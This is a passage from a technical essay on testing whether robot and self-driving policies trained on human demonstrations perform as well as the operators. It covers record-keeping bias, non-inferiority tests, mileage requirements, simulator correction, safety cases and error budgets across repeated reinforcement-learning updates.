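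Knowing how many failures were deleted is still not enough for a fair comparison if some attempts were harder than others. Suppose the object started in an easy position in 60 of the 120 attempts and a hard one in the other 60, and the operators succeeded in 57 of the easy attempts and 33 of the hard ones. Only 37% of the kept episodes would then have hard starts. If engineers tested the policy on the kept starting positions and it succeeded 78% of the time, it would seem to beat the operators' 75%, but the operators would have succeeded 80% of the time on that easier mix.

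Deletion can also mislead reinforcement learning. Suppose instead that the operators grasped a mug by the rim in 60 attempts and by the handle in 60. Every handle grasp worked and half of the rim grasps slipped, which again gives 90 successes and 30 failures. A clone of the kept episodes uses the rim a third of the time and succeeds in 83% of attempts, more often than the operators did. But every kept episode ends in success, so if the only reward is for completion, the discounted returns differ only by how long success took. If rim grasps are quicker, they appear better than handle grasps. RBI with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 would then raise their share from a third to a half, and the success rate would fall back to the operators' 75%.

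Keeping the failures is necessary to avoid this, but may not be enough. For one robomimic dataset, an operator started from 100 different positions and recorded two episodes from each, one placing the can correctly and one throwing it out of the workspace. Each success earned a reward and each failure earned none. Policies trained on this data with BCQ and CQL, two common offline reinforcement learning algorithms, succeeded 45% and 6% of the time. A behavior-cloned policy with memory, trained without the rewards, succeeded 70% of the time.

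#### Practice, resets and long sessions

An average success rate of 75% could come from operators who improved with practice, succeeding in 60% of their first 60 attempts and 90% of their last 60. The fair standard for a robot that replaces trained operators would then be 90%. RoboTurk's users adapted to noise in the phone's tracking after a few demonstrations, and Gandhi and colleagues gave people three practice episodes before recording began. If nobody logs the practice, analysts can't tell where on the learning curve the data start. Fatigue would instead lower success rates over time, which timestamps could reveal.

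Someone has to put the objects back between attempts, and a person who always puts a mug within easy reach makes the task easier. DROID's software addresses a related problem by choosing each task at random from a list, so that collectors don't favour easy tasks or nearby objects. Resets can also hide help that the robot won't have when it works alone, such as someone picking up a mug that has rolled off the table.

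Attempts in one session share an operator, a room and a camera position, so their outcomes tend to be similar. If each session has m attempts and the correlation between outcomes within a session is ρ, then n attempts are worth only about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts in ten sessions of 100 are worth about 92. Spread over 100 sessions of ten, they are worth about 526. DROID's collectors typically recorded up to 100 episodes in one scene before moving on, which saves effort but means that the number of episodes overstates the amount of evidence.

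### Does choosing the best demonstrations change the standard?

Several recent methods rank demonstrations and train only on the best. Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, needs no rewards or test runs. It scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between states and actions,

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S),

where the entropy H measures unpredictability. A demonstration scores well if its actions vary over the course of the task but are predictable from the situation. Filtering improved policies on robomimic tasks by 5–10%. On real robots, keeping the better half of the data beat using all of it in three of four tasks, with 10 or 15 test runs per policy. In the fourth, putting a pen in a cup, using everything was slightly better.

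In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) rank demonstrations by their effect on the policy's results. They run the trained policy and score each run as 1 for success and −1 for failure. For each demonstration, they estimate how much giving it more weight in training would have raised the probability of the robot's actions in each run. They multiply each estimate by the run's score and average over the runs. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely therefore rank low. On robomimic, policies trained on less than 33% of the data matched the state of the art.

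*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which also learns from the policy's own successes and failures and removes demonstrations that it classifies as unreliable. The paper reports that the resulting policies were significantly more robust than policies trained on all the data, in simulation and on real robots. It also notes that removing demonstrations may leave fewer states covered by the training data. CUPID and Demo-SCORE share DAgger's drawback of having to run an unproven policy.

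Robomimic's results show that discarding weaker operators' demonstrations can make a cloned policy worse. On the nut task, a clone with memory succeeded 78% of the time when trained on all 300 demonstrations, but 66% when trained on only the 100 from the better pair of operators. A clone without memory did better with the smaller set, at 59% against 53%.

A company that filters its demonstrations to train only on the best operators should still compare the policy with all operators, unless it states otherwise. Suppose three equally large groups of operators succeed 95%, 85% and 60% of the time, for an average of 80%, and the company trains only on the best group. A policy that succeeds 88% of the time is better than the average operator but worse than the group it learned from. Either standard could be reasonable, but the company should choose one before it sees the result.

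The proofs assume that the records are a fair sample of the baseline policy's behaviour. Selecting episodes for their good outcomes breaks this assumption, because some of those outcomes were due to luck. A filter can also favour the wrong operators. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering method, DemInf, may favour demonstrations in which the robot pauses for a long time, because standing still is easy to predict. It is safest to train the candidate policy on filtered data and estimate the operators' performance from separate, unfiltered sessions.

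### Cost and privacy

Much of the effort behind each recorded hour goes into the work between recordings. DROID's 50 collectors took 12 months to record 350 hours of successful episodes, about seven hours each, but they also had to move the robot, calibrate its cameras and set up each scene. RoboTurk produced 137.5 hours of successful demonstrations in 22 hours of use, because an average of at least six people worked at once and the simulated scenes didn't need tidying by hand. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts also require equipment, energy and human supervision. Keeping failed attempts adds little to any of these demands, since the operator has already spent the time.

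The more important objection to detailed records may be that an operator's failure rate also measures job performance. DROID's public data give a collector ID and a building name for every episode, and the paper names the collectors, so a colleague could probably identify some of them. Operators who expect their failures to affect their pay have a reason to avoid hard attempts or mark doubtful ones as successes. A company can replace names with codes and keep the key from managers, but each person needs the same code in every session.

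### A minimum record for each session

| Record | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Operator's code, previous hours on the interface and number of practice attempts | Separates novices from trained operators |
| Interface, software version, camera views shown and measured delay | Keeps results from different set-ups apart |
| Starting positions, drawn at random before each attempt | Lets the policy face the same mix of easy and hard starts |
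| Every attempt, including abandoned ones, with start and end times | Gives the true success rate and shows learning or tiredness |
| Outcome under a written rule, judged by someone other than the operator | Lets the same rule apply to the policy |
| Every reset, and every time a person touched the scene | Reveals help that the robot won't have when it works alone |
| Reason for leaving any episode out of training | Lets analysts reconstruct the full group of operators |

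DROID includes the operators' codes and the failed attempts, but the collectors judged their own success. The features that Khazatsky and colleagues list for each episode don't include practice, delay or resets. A company that wants to compare a policy with its operators would have to add these records before collection starts, because nobody can recover them from the video with much confidence.

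## How can the claim be tested before the human hands over control?

After measuring its drivers or operators, a company still has to show that the policy matches them. It can use a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use when a new treatment only has to be about as good as the existing one. The company starts by assuming that the policy is worse than the people by at least a stated margin. It can claim "no worse" only if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

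Whoever runs the test has to choose three numbers before it starts. The *margin* is the largest acceptable shortfall, and works like ζ in safe policy improvement. The *confidence level* works like 1 − δ. The *power* is the chance that a good enough policy passes. Statistics can't determine the right margin. Germany's ethics commission would allow no shortfall on the road, because it required automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers.

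Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. Suppose operators succeed in 15 of 20 attempts and the policy succeeds in 11 of 20. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.18), but the same results are compatible with a policy that is 44 percentage points worse. With two attempts each, almost no policy would differ significantly from the operators, so a company that treated "no significant difference" as a pass could pass more easily by testing less.

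A non-inferiority test takes more data. With a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, the operators and the policy each need about 232 attempts for 80% power if both truly succeed 75% of the time. Halving the margin to 5 points raises this to about 930. If the policy actually succeeds 80% of the time and the operators 75%, 96 attempts each are enough for the 10-point margin.

### How many miles would it take?

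The best-known calculation for cars comes from RAND, where Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to match human drivers. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting F to that rate and the chance to 5% gives

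n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 222 million miles without a death, assuming one death per 74 million miles, the more recent figure that Koopman and Widen use.

This test has very low statistical power. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail it 95% of the time, and one twice as safe would still fail 78% of the time. A fleet would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. Allowing one death makes the test less strict but raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

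Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to show that it is safer at all. They suggest that a non-inferiority test might reduce the mileage. The last row of the table applies their formula to such a test, with a margin of 10%.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
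| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles for a 20% safer fleet to show that it is safer (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Miles for the same fleet to show that it is at most 10% worse (80% power) | 5 billion | 71 million | 29 million |

The margin cuts the mileage by more than half, but only because this fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would need about 57 billion miles to show that it caused at most 10% more deaths than they do.

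*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and two similar ones rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This affects the comparisons in the last two rows, but not the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. For example, Kalra and Paddock estimate that a 20% safer fleet would need 5 billion miles at 50% power, but an exact calculation gives about 6.4 billion, which makes test drives even less practical.

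A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Ten thousand cars could do it in under seven weeks, but putting that many unproven cars on public roads would itself be deployment. Safety drivers would reduce the danger, but the test would then measure the combined safety of the cars and their drivers. Waymo's driverless fleet reached about this distance only in mid-2026, after years of carrying passengers.

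The calculation also assumes that the policy, the roads and the human death rate stay the same. Kalra and Paddock note that the US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Software changes much faster. If a company drives 70 million miles with each of four releases and nobody dies, the combined 280 million miles support the claim that its software matches human drivers only if all four releases are equally safe. The latest release's own miles rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

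Engineers may have good reasons to think that an update changed little, but Waymo's school-bus fault began with a particular software release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, acknowledges that assuming nothing changes is normally wrong but still describes the calculation as a useful check. A claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

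### How many attempts does a robot need?

The same reasoning works for robot attempts. If a robot never fails in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 20 successes in a row, the limit is 13.9%, so the robot could still fail one time in eight. To show a failure rate below 5%, it would need 59 successes in a row.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of this limit that allows for failures, and one failure in 20 attempts raises it to 21.6%. An attempt counts as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or doesn't finish the task, because otherwise a policy could look perfectly safe by stopping at once. The statistical limit holds only if the attempts are independent, so every simulated episode starts from a fresh random state. The paper repeats the test with different amounts of sensor and motor noise to map the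 conditions in which the policy is reliable. Each result on the map can be wrong, so with 25 noise settings and 90% confidence in each, two or three limits could be too low.

Comparing two success rates takes many more attempts. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. In 39 studies of robot hands that reported the number of real attempts behind each success rate, Abuelsamen found that the median was 15 and the most common number was 10.

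Testing the operator and the policy from the same starting positions helps, because neither then benefits from easier starts. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs of attempts can reveal a 20-percentage-point difference in success rate if exactly one side succeeds in 30% of pairs. Under the same assumption, a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin requires about 186 pairs if the two success rates are equal. Matched pairs suit this comparison well because a robot can switch between operator and policy from one attempt to the next.

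#### Stopping early

Researchers tend to check results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present STEP, a sequential test that accounts for these repeated checks. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable overall chance of a false positive, such as 5%. STEP divides that chance among the attempts and calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping.

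In a test of folding a red towel, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts and another in 92%. STEP would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 attempts per policy, depending on the maximum number of attempts chosen. Across all the experiments, it needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential methods.

Close comparisons still require many trials. A robot succeeded in putting a carrot on a plate 59% of the time in one set of conditions and 68% in another, but 100 attempts in each were too few to show whether the difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 would be needed. They warn against reading the undecided result as proof that the two rates are equal.

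A later method scores partial progress as well as complete success. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, the evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen before the pair is run. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the new policy is better. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer attempts than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only successes and failures.

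Both methods test whether one policy is better than another. The second is easy to convert into a non-inferiority test by using r₁ − r₀ + m in the formula, where m is the margin and r₀ is the operator's score. If the policy is worse by at least m, the expected multiplier is still at most 1. A policy that performs as well as its operators gains evidence on average, so it can pass. But partial credit is misleading for some failures. A robot that carries a mug to the shelf and then drops it would get credit for most of the task despite breaking the mug.

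#### Scoring without knowing who was in control

People who hope a policy will succeed may give it easier starts or score it generously. According to Abuelsamen, a team at the Toyota Research Institute guards against this with blind testing. For each starting position, the team runs the policies in random order and hides which one is in control. It makes 50 attempts on real hardware and 200 in simulation for every combination of policy, task and condition. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

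Fifty attempts is a lot for this field, but if success rates are around 65%, a difference must be about 27 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Operators will know when they are controlling the robot, but the person who scores the outcome can be kept from knowing who or what controlled it.

### What can simulation add?

A simulator can run thousands of attempts in the time a real robot makes a few, but it may be wrong. Its error enters the claim as follows:

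real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses.

Only real attempts can measure the last term. Suppose a policy never fails in a million simulated attempts, and engineers repeat 300 of them on a real robot, again without failures. At 95% confidence, the simulator could still be missing failures in about 1% of attempts, so the engineers can only claim that the policy's failure rate is at most about 1%. Another million simulated attempts wouldn't lower this limit.

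*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) corrects the simulated score using paired attempts, one in simulation and one in reality. It takes the average simulated score over all cases and adds the average of the real score minus the simulated score in each pair. If the policy scores 80% in simulation overall, but 78% in simulation and 70% in reality on the paired cases, the corrected estimate is 72%.

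In one experiment, a robot picked up 60 different objects, each from five starting positions. The researchers simulated the same objects and up to 700 others. The extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 points to 16, which saved over 25% of the real tests. A second experiment with another policy saved just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, real and simulated scores no longer correlated and the simulations saved no real tests. The correction helps only if the real-minus-simulated differences vary less than the real scores.

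The guarantee also requires the extra simulated cases to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a separate library and removed types that had no real counterpart. The guarantee therefore applies only to the extent that the library resembles the real objects.

A simulator that ranks policies well can still give the wrong success rate. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained on real robot data in 120 simulated tasks and found that the overall results correlated with those of a real-world benchmark. The correlation supports using the simulator to choose between policies, but it doesn't show that the best one, which succeeded 28% of the time in simulation, would do so as often in a real kitchen. Abuelsamen cites a case in which one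 policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. The simulated success rate was too low in that case, but an error of that size in the other direction would be dangerous.

#### Four substitutes for miles

Car companies can replay recorded drives and compare the policy's choices with the driver's. This tests whether the policy detects hazards such as cyclists and chooses sensible actions in situations that human drivers reached. But the recorded traffic can't respond to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the driver did, the car behind continues as recorded and may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Importance-weighted bounds don't require simulated traffic, but they become useless over long drives.

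In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the policy. Engineers can estimate a crash rate by multiplying how often each type of situation occurs by how often the policy crashes in it, and adding up the results. If pedestrians step out once in 1,000 miles and the policy hits two in 10,000 of them, this situation adds 0.2 crashes per million miles. Engineers can simulate rare situations far more often than they occur and correct the estimate for this afterwards. The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies and the behaviour of the simulated people, and it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include. Badithela and colleagues note that an inaccurate mix of situations biases even a statistically careful estimate.

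Engineers can also reconstruct human crashes from police reports and physical evidence, then replace one of the drivers with the policy. They can test whether the policy does better than an attentive person would by running a *reference driver model*, which simulates how such a person would respond, in the same situations. This tests the policy on conflicts known to be dangerous, without waiting for them to happen again.

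However, a collection of human crashes leaves out the conflicts that people handled without crashing. Suppose drivers met 100,100 similar conflicts and crashed in 100 of them. Suppose also that the policy would avoid 80 of those crashes but would crash in one in 1,000 of the other 100,000 conflicts. It would then crash 20 + 100 = 120 times, so it would be worse than the drivers even though it prevents 80% of their crashes.

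The reference model adds its own error. At 17 miles per hour, a car travels 3.8 metres in half a second and needs about 4.1 metres to stop under hard braking. Changing the model's reaction time by half a second can therefore decide whether the modelled driver hits a child. After the Santa Monica crash, Koopman objected that such a model leaves out what a careful driver does beforehand, and that objection applies here too.

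*Learned world models* are neural networks that predict future camera images from the current ones and the policy's actions. Engineers can create new scenes from a picture or a written description, which is much quicker than building a conventional simulator. Badithela and colleagues point out that these models still hallucinate and do not reliably reproduce real physics. A model trained mostly on uneventful driving also has few examples of crashes to learn from. For now, world models are better suited to finding possible failures for engineers to check than to estimating how often failures occur.

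### Handing over in stages

The policy can first run in the background while a person drives. It receives the car's sensor data and computes actions, but the car doesn't carry them out. This tests the policy on real roads at little cost and with almost no added risk. It can reveal objects the policy missed, computer faults and decisions that differ from the driver's.

Silent running can't show the consequences of the policy's own actions, because the driver's actions determine what happens next. If the policy would drift towards the kerb, the driver keeps the car in its lane, so small errors never build up. A policy that had merely learned to repeat the previous action at red lights would look almost perfect in this test.

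Supervised operation does show those consequences until the supervisor steps in. Companies often measure the miles between interventions, but this number is easy to misread. Suppose policy A needs ten interventions in 10,000 miles and would have crashed in one of those cases without help. Policy B needs four over the same distance and would have crashed in two. B goes farther between interventions, but it would have crashed twice as often without a supervisor. Interventions also become rarer if supervisors pay less attention or the company chooses easier routes. Gao and colleagues note that reducing interventions can make a robot less safe if it goes without help it needs.

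Kalra and Paddock describe developers analysing each intervention afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed. This is better than a raw count of interventions, but it relies on a simulation of what would have happened and misses dangerous moments when nobody intervened.

Crash rates under supervision are also hard to interpret. If supervised cars crash once per million miles and their supervisors prevent 90% of the crashes the policy would otherwise cause, removing the supervisors raises the rate to 10 per million miles. If they prevent 98%, it rises to 50. Few companies could measure their supervisors' success rate accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

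The last stage is removing the supervisor, at first from a few machines in limited conditions. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 90,000 miles in 90 days. If they have no injury crashes, the 95% upper limit on their injury crash rate is 33 per million miles, almost nine times Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. This initial deployment can therefore reveal only very serious faults.

The same limit can guide the expansion. After n miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so another n miles should cause at most three such crashes on average if nothing important changes. Doubling the total distance at each stage therefore keeps the expected number of injury crashes per stage to about three or fewer. Since the company checks the results repeatedly, it needs a sequential test here as well.

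### Putting the evidence together

No single test can establish the claim, so developers assemble a *safety case*, a structured argument that links a claim about the machine to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. For a car, the claim might be that one software release, in one city, causes at most 10% more injury crashes than careful and competent drivers would. The table shows how evidence could support this claim.

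| Part of the argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's return is no lower than its demonstrators' | Safe policy improvement, or weighted estimates from separate records | Collisions may count too little in the return |
| It handles known conflicts as well as a careful driver | Reconstructed crashes and closed-loop simulation | The reference model, and conflicts that nobody included |
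| The simulator is accurate enough | Paired real and simulated runs | Too few pairs to reveal rare errors |
| It copes with situations that its own actions create | Supervised operation | Supervisors prevent the outcomes that matter |
| Its crash rate is acceptable without supervision | Gradual removal of supervisors | Little mileage, most of it after the handover has begun |

Using several kinds of evidence doesn't automatically make the conclusion more certain. If all five parts have to hold and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Keeping the total at 5% requires 99% confidence in each part, which takes about 50% more failure-free trials. Two parts can also fail together, since an error in how the simulator models braking would affect both the reconstructed crashes and any analysis of what would have happened without an intervention.

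Mileage is more useful when it adds to existing evidence, as the mailing-list post argues. Suppose that before launch, engineers think there is a 90% chance that their policy causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and a 10% chance that a fault makes it cause five times as many. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the fault falls to about 1%. If they had initially put the chance of a fault at 50%, it would still be about 8%. The argument depends on whether the earlier tests justify the 90%, and on whether these two possibilities are the only ones.

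A safety case should also state in advance which results would end the trial. For the ten cars above, the company could restore the supervisors after a second injury crash. A fleet that matched Waymo's human benchmark would have two or more such crashes in its first 90,000 miles only about 5% of the time.

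## What happens when reinforcement learning goes on changing the policy?

A safety case covers one version of a policy, and every update creates a new version. The new version takes different actions, so it reaches situations that the old one rarely did. Suppose an update makes a car follow the vehicle ahead by one second instead of two. Records of the old version contain few examples of emergency braking at the shorter distance, so there is least evidence about the driving that the update introduced.

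### Fifty updates, one allowance

Suppose a company releases 50 updates, and each has a 5% chance of falling below the human floor. The expected number of failures is 2.5. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real updates share training data and simulators, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. With the same 5% for each update, the chance of at least one failure could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

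The engineers can keep the total at 5% by dividing it among the updates. If they plan 50 updates, each gets 0.1%. If they don't know how many there will be, they can allot 5%/(k(k + 1)) to update k, because these shares never add up to more than 5%. Neither method requires the results for different updates to be independent. The last two columns of the table give the number of consecutive successes a robot needs to show that its failure rate is below 5%.

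| Division of the 5% | Allowance, update 1 | Allowance, update 50 | Attempts, update 1 | Attempts, update 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 59 | 59 |
| Equal shares for 50 updates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 135 | 135 |
| Shrinking shares, no limit on updates | 2.5% | 0.002% | 72 | 212 |

The stricter test takes about two to four times as many attempts, which is practical for a robot that rarely breaks anything. Each update must also be tested on records that weren't used to choose it, and must meet the original human standard. If each update could instead be up to one percentage point worse than the previous one, 50 updates could lower the success rate from 75% to 25%, and every one would pass.

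Not every change to the network's parameters needs a share of the allowance, because a company can collect experience in batches, train offline and release only the result. Gao and colleagues note that this approach leaves room for independent validation between updates. Under the new UN regulation, cars can't rely on learning as they drive, so for cars the updates to count are software releases.

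### Does it help to take smaller steps?

Instead of testing more, engineers could make each change smaller. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied chains of policies trained from fixed records. The first policy stays close to the recorded actions, and each later one stays close to its predecessor. They prove that, from the first policy to the last, the objective changes by at least

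(a term for the distance moved, never negative) − Σξ − 2ε.

Here ξ is the error in carrying out each step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated objective for any policy in the chain. The estimation error counts only twice, however many steps there are.

The bound holds only if the Q-value estimates stay fixed throughout the chain and ε covers the last policy, which may be far from anything in the records. The estimated objective also averages over the recorded states rather than the states the new policy would reach, so increasing it doesn't guarantee a higher return.

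The experiments, on nine simulated locomotion tasks, gave mixed results. When the total permitted change was large, training in one step gave very low scores in 54% of settings, compared with 25% for a chain of four steps. But with a different training method and recordings from expert policies, training in one step kept scores high on two tasks, while longer chains made them collapse. Sarafian and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to improve an RBI policy a second time from the same records. When the demonstrators are already good, a long chain can improve the policy only a little and may make it much worse.

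### Waymo's recordings and the hardest situations

The alternative is to let the policy learn from the consequences of its own actions, and for cars, that usually means in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions.

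The second term is behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. This term has the most influence in situations with many recordings, while the reward matters more in unfamiliar ones. The reward only penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and Lu and colleagues rely on the imitation term for everything else about good driving.

They split the recordings into ten-second segments and trained a separate model to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss when an existing Waymo planner drove them in simulation. They used its predictions to test the policies on the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments. A policy failed a segment if it touched another object or left the road. The table gives failure rates for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data.

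| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation trained in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

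On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. On the full test set it failed slightly more often, though the difference is within the variation between training runs, and it covered less distance. (The full test set comes from a separate dataset, which may be why its failure rates are higher than those for the hardest 50%.)

Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL. BC-SAC had 8 glancing collisions to MGAIL's 16, but it caused 7 collisions by encroaching on another lane, while MGAIL caused none. The reward contains no traffic rules, so only imitation training taught the policy to stay in its lane.

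All of these comparisons are with other policies. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment is one failure every six minutes, which would be unacceptable in a human driver. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and can't react. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from its own recorded path. But even if the same share applied to the full test set and none of those collisions would happen on a real road, the policy would still fail about every nine or ten minutes. The experiment is good evidence that rewards help a clone in dangerous situations, but it doesn't provide any that the resulting policy is as safe as the drivers it learned from.

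Other developers have combined the two methods for similar reasons. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) explain in *CIMRL* that Nuro, another self-driving company, uses imitation because human-like behaviour is hard to express as a reward, and reinforcement learning because imitation accumulates errors in unfamiliar situations. Peng, Luo and colleagues at Waymo applied reinforcement learning to models of other road users and reduced their collision rate (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*). Such models could make simulated traffic more realistic. But if the simulated drivers became better than real ones at avoiding collisions, a policy trained among them could learn to rely on others to get out of its way.

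### Robots that practise

Robots can practise on the real task because most of their failures are cheap. RECAP, the method that Physical Intelligence used to train π*0.6, has four steps, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) repeat once or more for each task:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert teleoperator watches and corrects mistakes.
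2. Train a value network on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Label each recorded action "positive" if its estimated advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. Train the policy to predict actions given these labels, then ask it for "positive" actions when it runs.

Each round of training starts from the same general-purpose model instead of the latest version, which the researchers found useful for preventing drift. They also found that one round was often enough for a significant improvement. Fewer rounds mean fewer updates to test, which uses less of the error budget.

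The robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or pair of shorts, 500 to fold a button-up shirt, 200 to make a double espresso without spilling coffee or dropping equipment, and 600 to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and at least halved the failure rate on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

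Doubling a robot's successes per hour doesn't make an hour of operation much safer. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts an hour and fails two of them. If its failure rate falls from 20% to 10% and its successes rise from 8 to 16 an hour, it makes about 17.8 attempts an hour and fails 1.8 of them, so someone standing next to it sees nearly as many failures, such as dropped cups, as before.

Amin and colleagues want robots to become faster and more robust than human teleoperators, but they compared RECAP only with earlier versions of the model, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and two other training methods. Without the operators' success rates under the same time limits, nobody can tell whether the final policy was better or worse than the operators.

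The theory behind the labels guarantees only that, if the advantages are correct, the new policy will be better than whatever produced the data. After the first round, the data comes from a mixture of the operators and earlier versions of the policy. If operators succeed 90% of the time, earlier versions succeed 60% of the time, and each supplied half the attempts, the mixture succeeds 75% of the time. A new policy that succeeds 80% of the time is better than the mixture but still worse than the operators.

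HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also learns from demonstrations and corrections, keeping both in the stored experience that its reinforcement learning algorithm trains on. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL and two others on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Training for each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, after which the robot practises while a person corrects it with a 3D mouse. The researchers measured how often the robot succeeded by itself and how often a person intervened, and they tested some of the final policies with no human help. These are the right conditions for testing autonomy, but the study again compares learning methods only with each other, not with the person who corrects the robot.

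### What corrections do to the records

Corrections, like DAgger's extra data, come from states that the policy itself reaches. But the policy was failing in most of those states, which makes the records misleading in two ways.

Success rates in takeovers understate the operators' skill. An operator who succeeds in 95% of attempts from a normal start might save only 60% of those that the robot has already spoiled. If the company estimated human skill from takeovers, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would seem better than this operator. To measure that skill, the company needs separate sessions in which people do the whole task.

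Rescues also make the policy's mistakes look harmless. Suppose a quick grip slips 10% of the time and a slow one 1% of the time. After a slip, the robot recovers 10% of the time by itself and 95% of the time with a supervisor's help. With the supervisor, the quick grip succeeds in 99.5% of attempts and the slow one in 99.95%, so a policy with any reward for speed will probably choose the quick one. Without the supervisor, the success rates are 91% and 99.1%.

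RECAP can add both the robot's part and the human's part of a corrected attempt to the training data. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, its value network will learn success rates with human supervision. Engineers can avoid this by counting every takeover as a failure of the policy, while still using the human's actions as demonstrations. They also have to check the quality of those actions, because treating all corrections as positive assumes that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality, partly because taking over is disruptive.

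### A guardian who takes over

Corrections can also prevent accidents during training. In the simulated driving experiments of Peng and colleagues, the guardian is an expert policy with a switch. The switch accepts the learner's action if the guardian would choose it with probability at least η, and otherwise substitutes the guardian's own action. If the guardian's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε in every state, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training is at most

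ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where K measures how wide a range of actions the switch accepts. The part before the brackets is the limit for the guardian driving alone.

With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and K = 1, the brackets come to 1 + 10 + 99 = 110. A guardian that makes one unsafe choice in a million steps would make one about every 28 hours at ten decisions a second. The theorem guarantees only that the learner protected by this guardian has a rate of no more than about one every 15 minutes.

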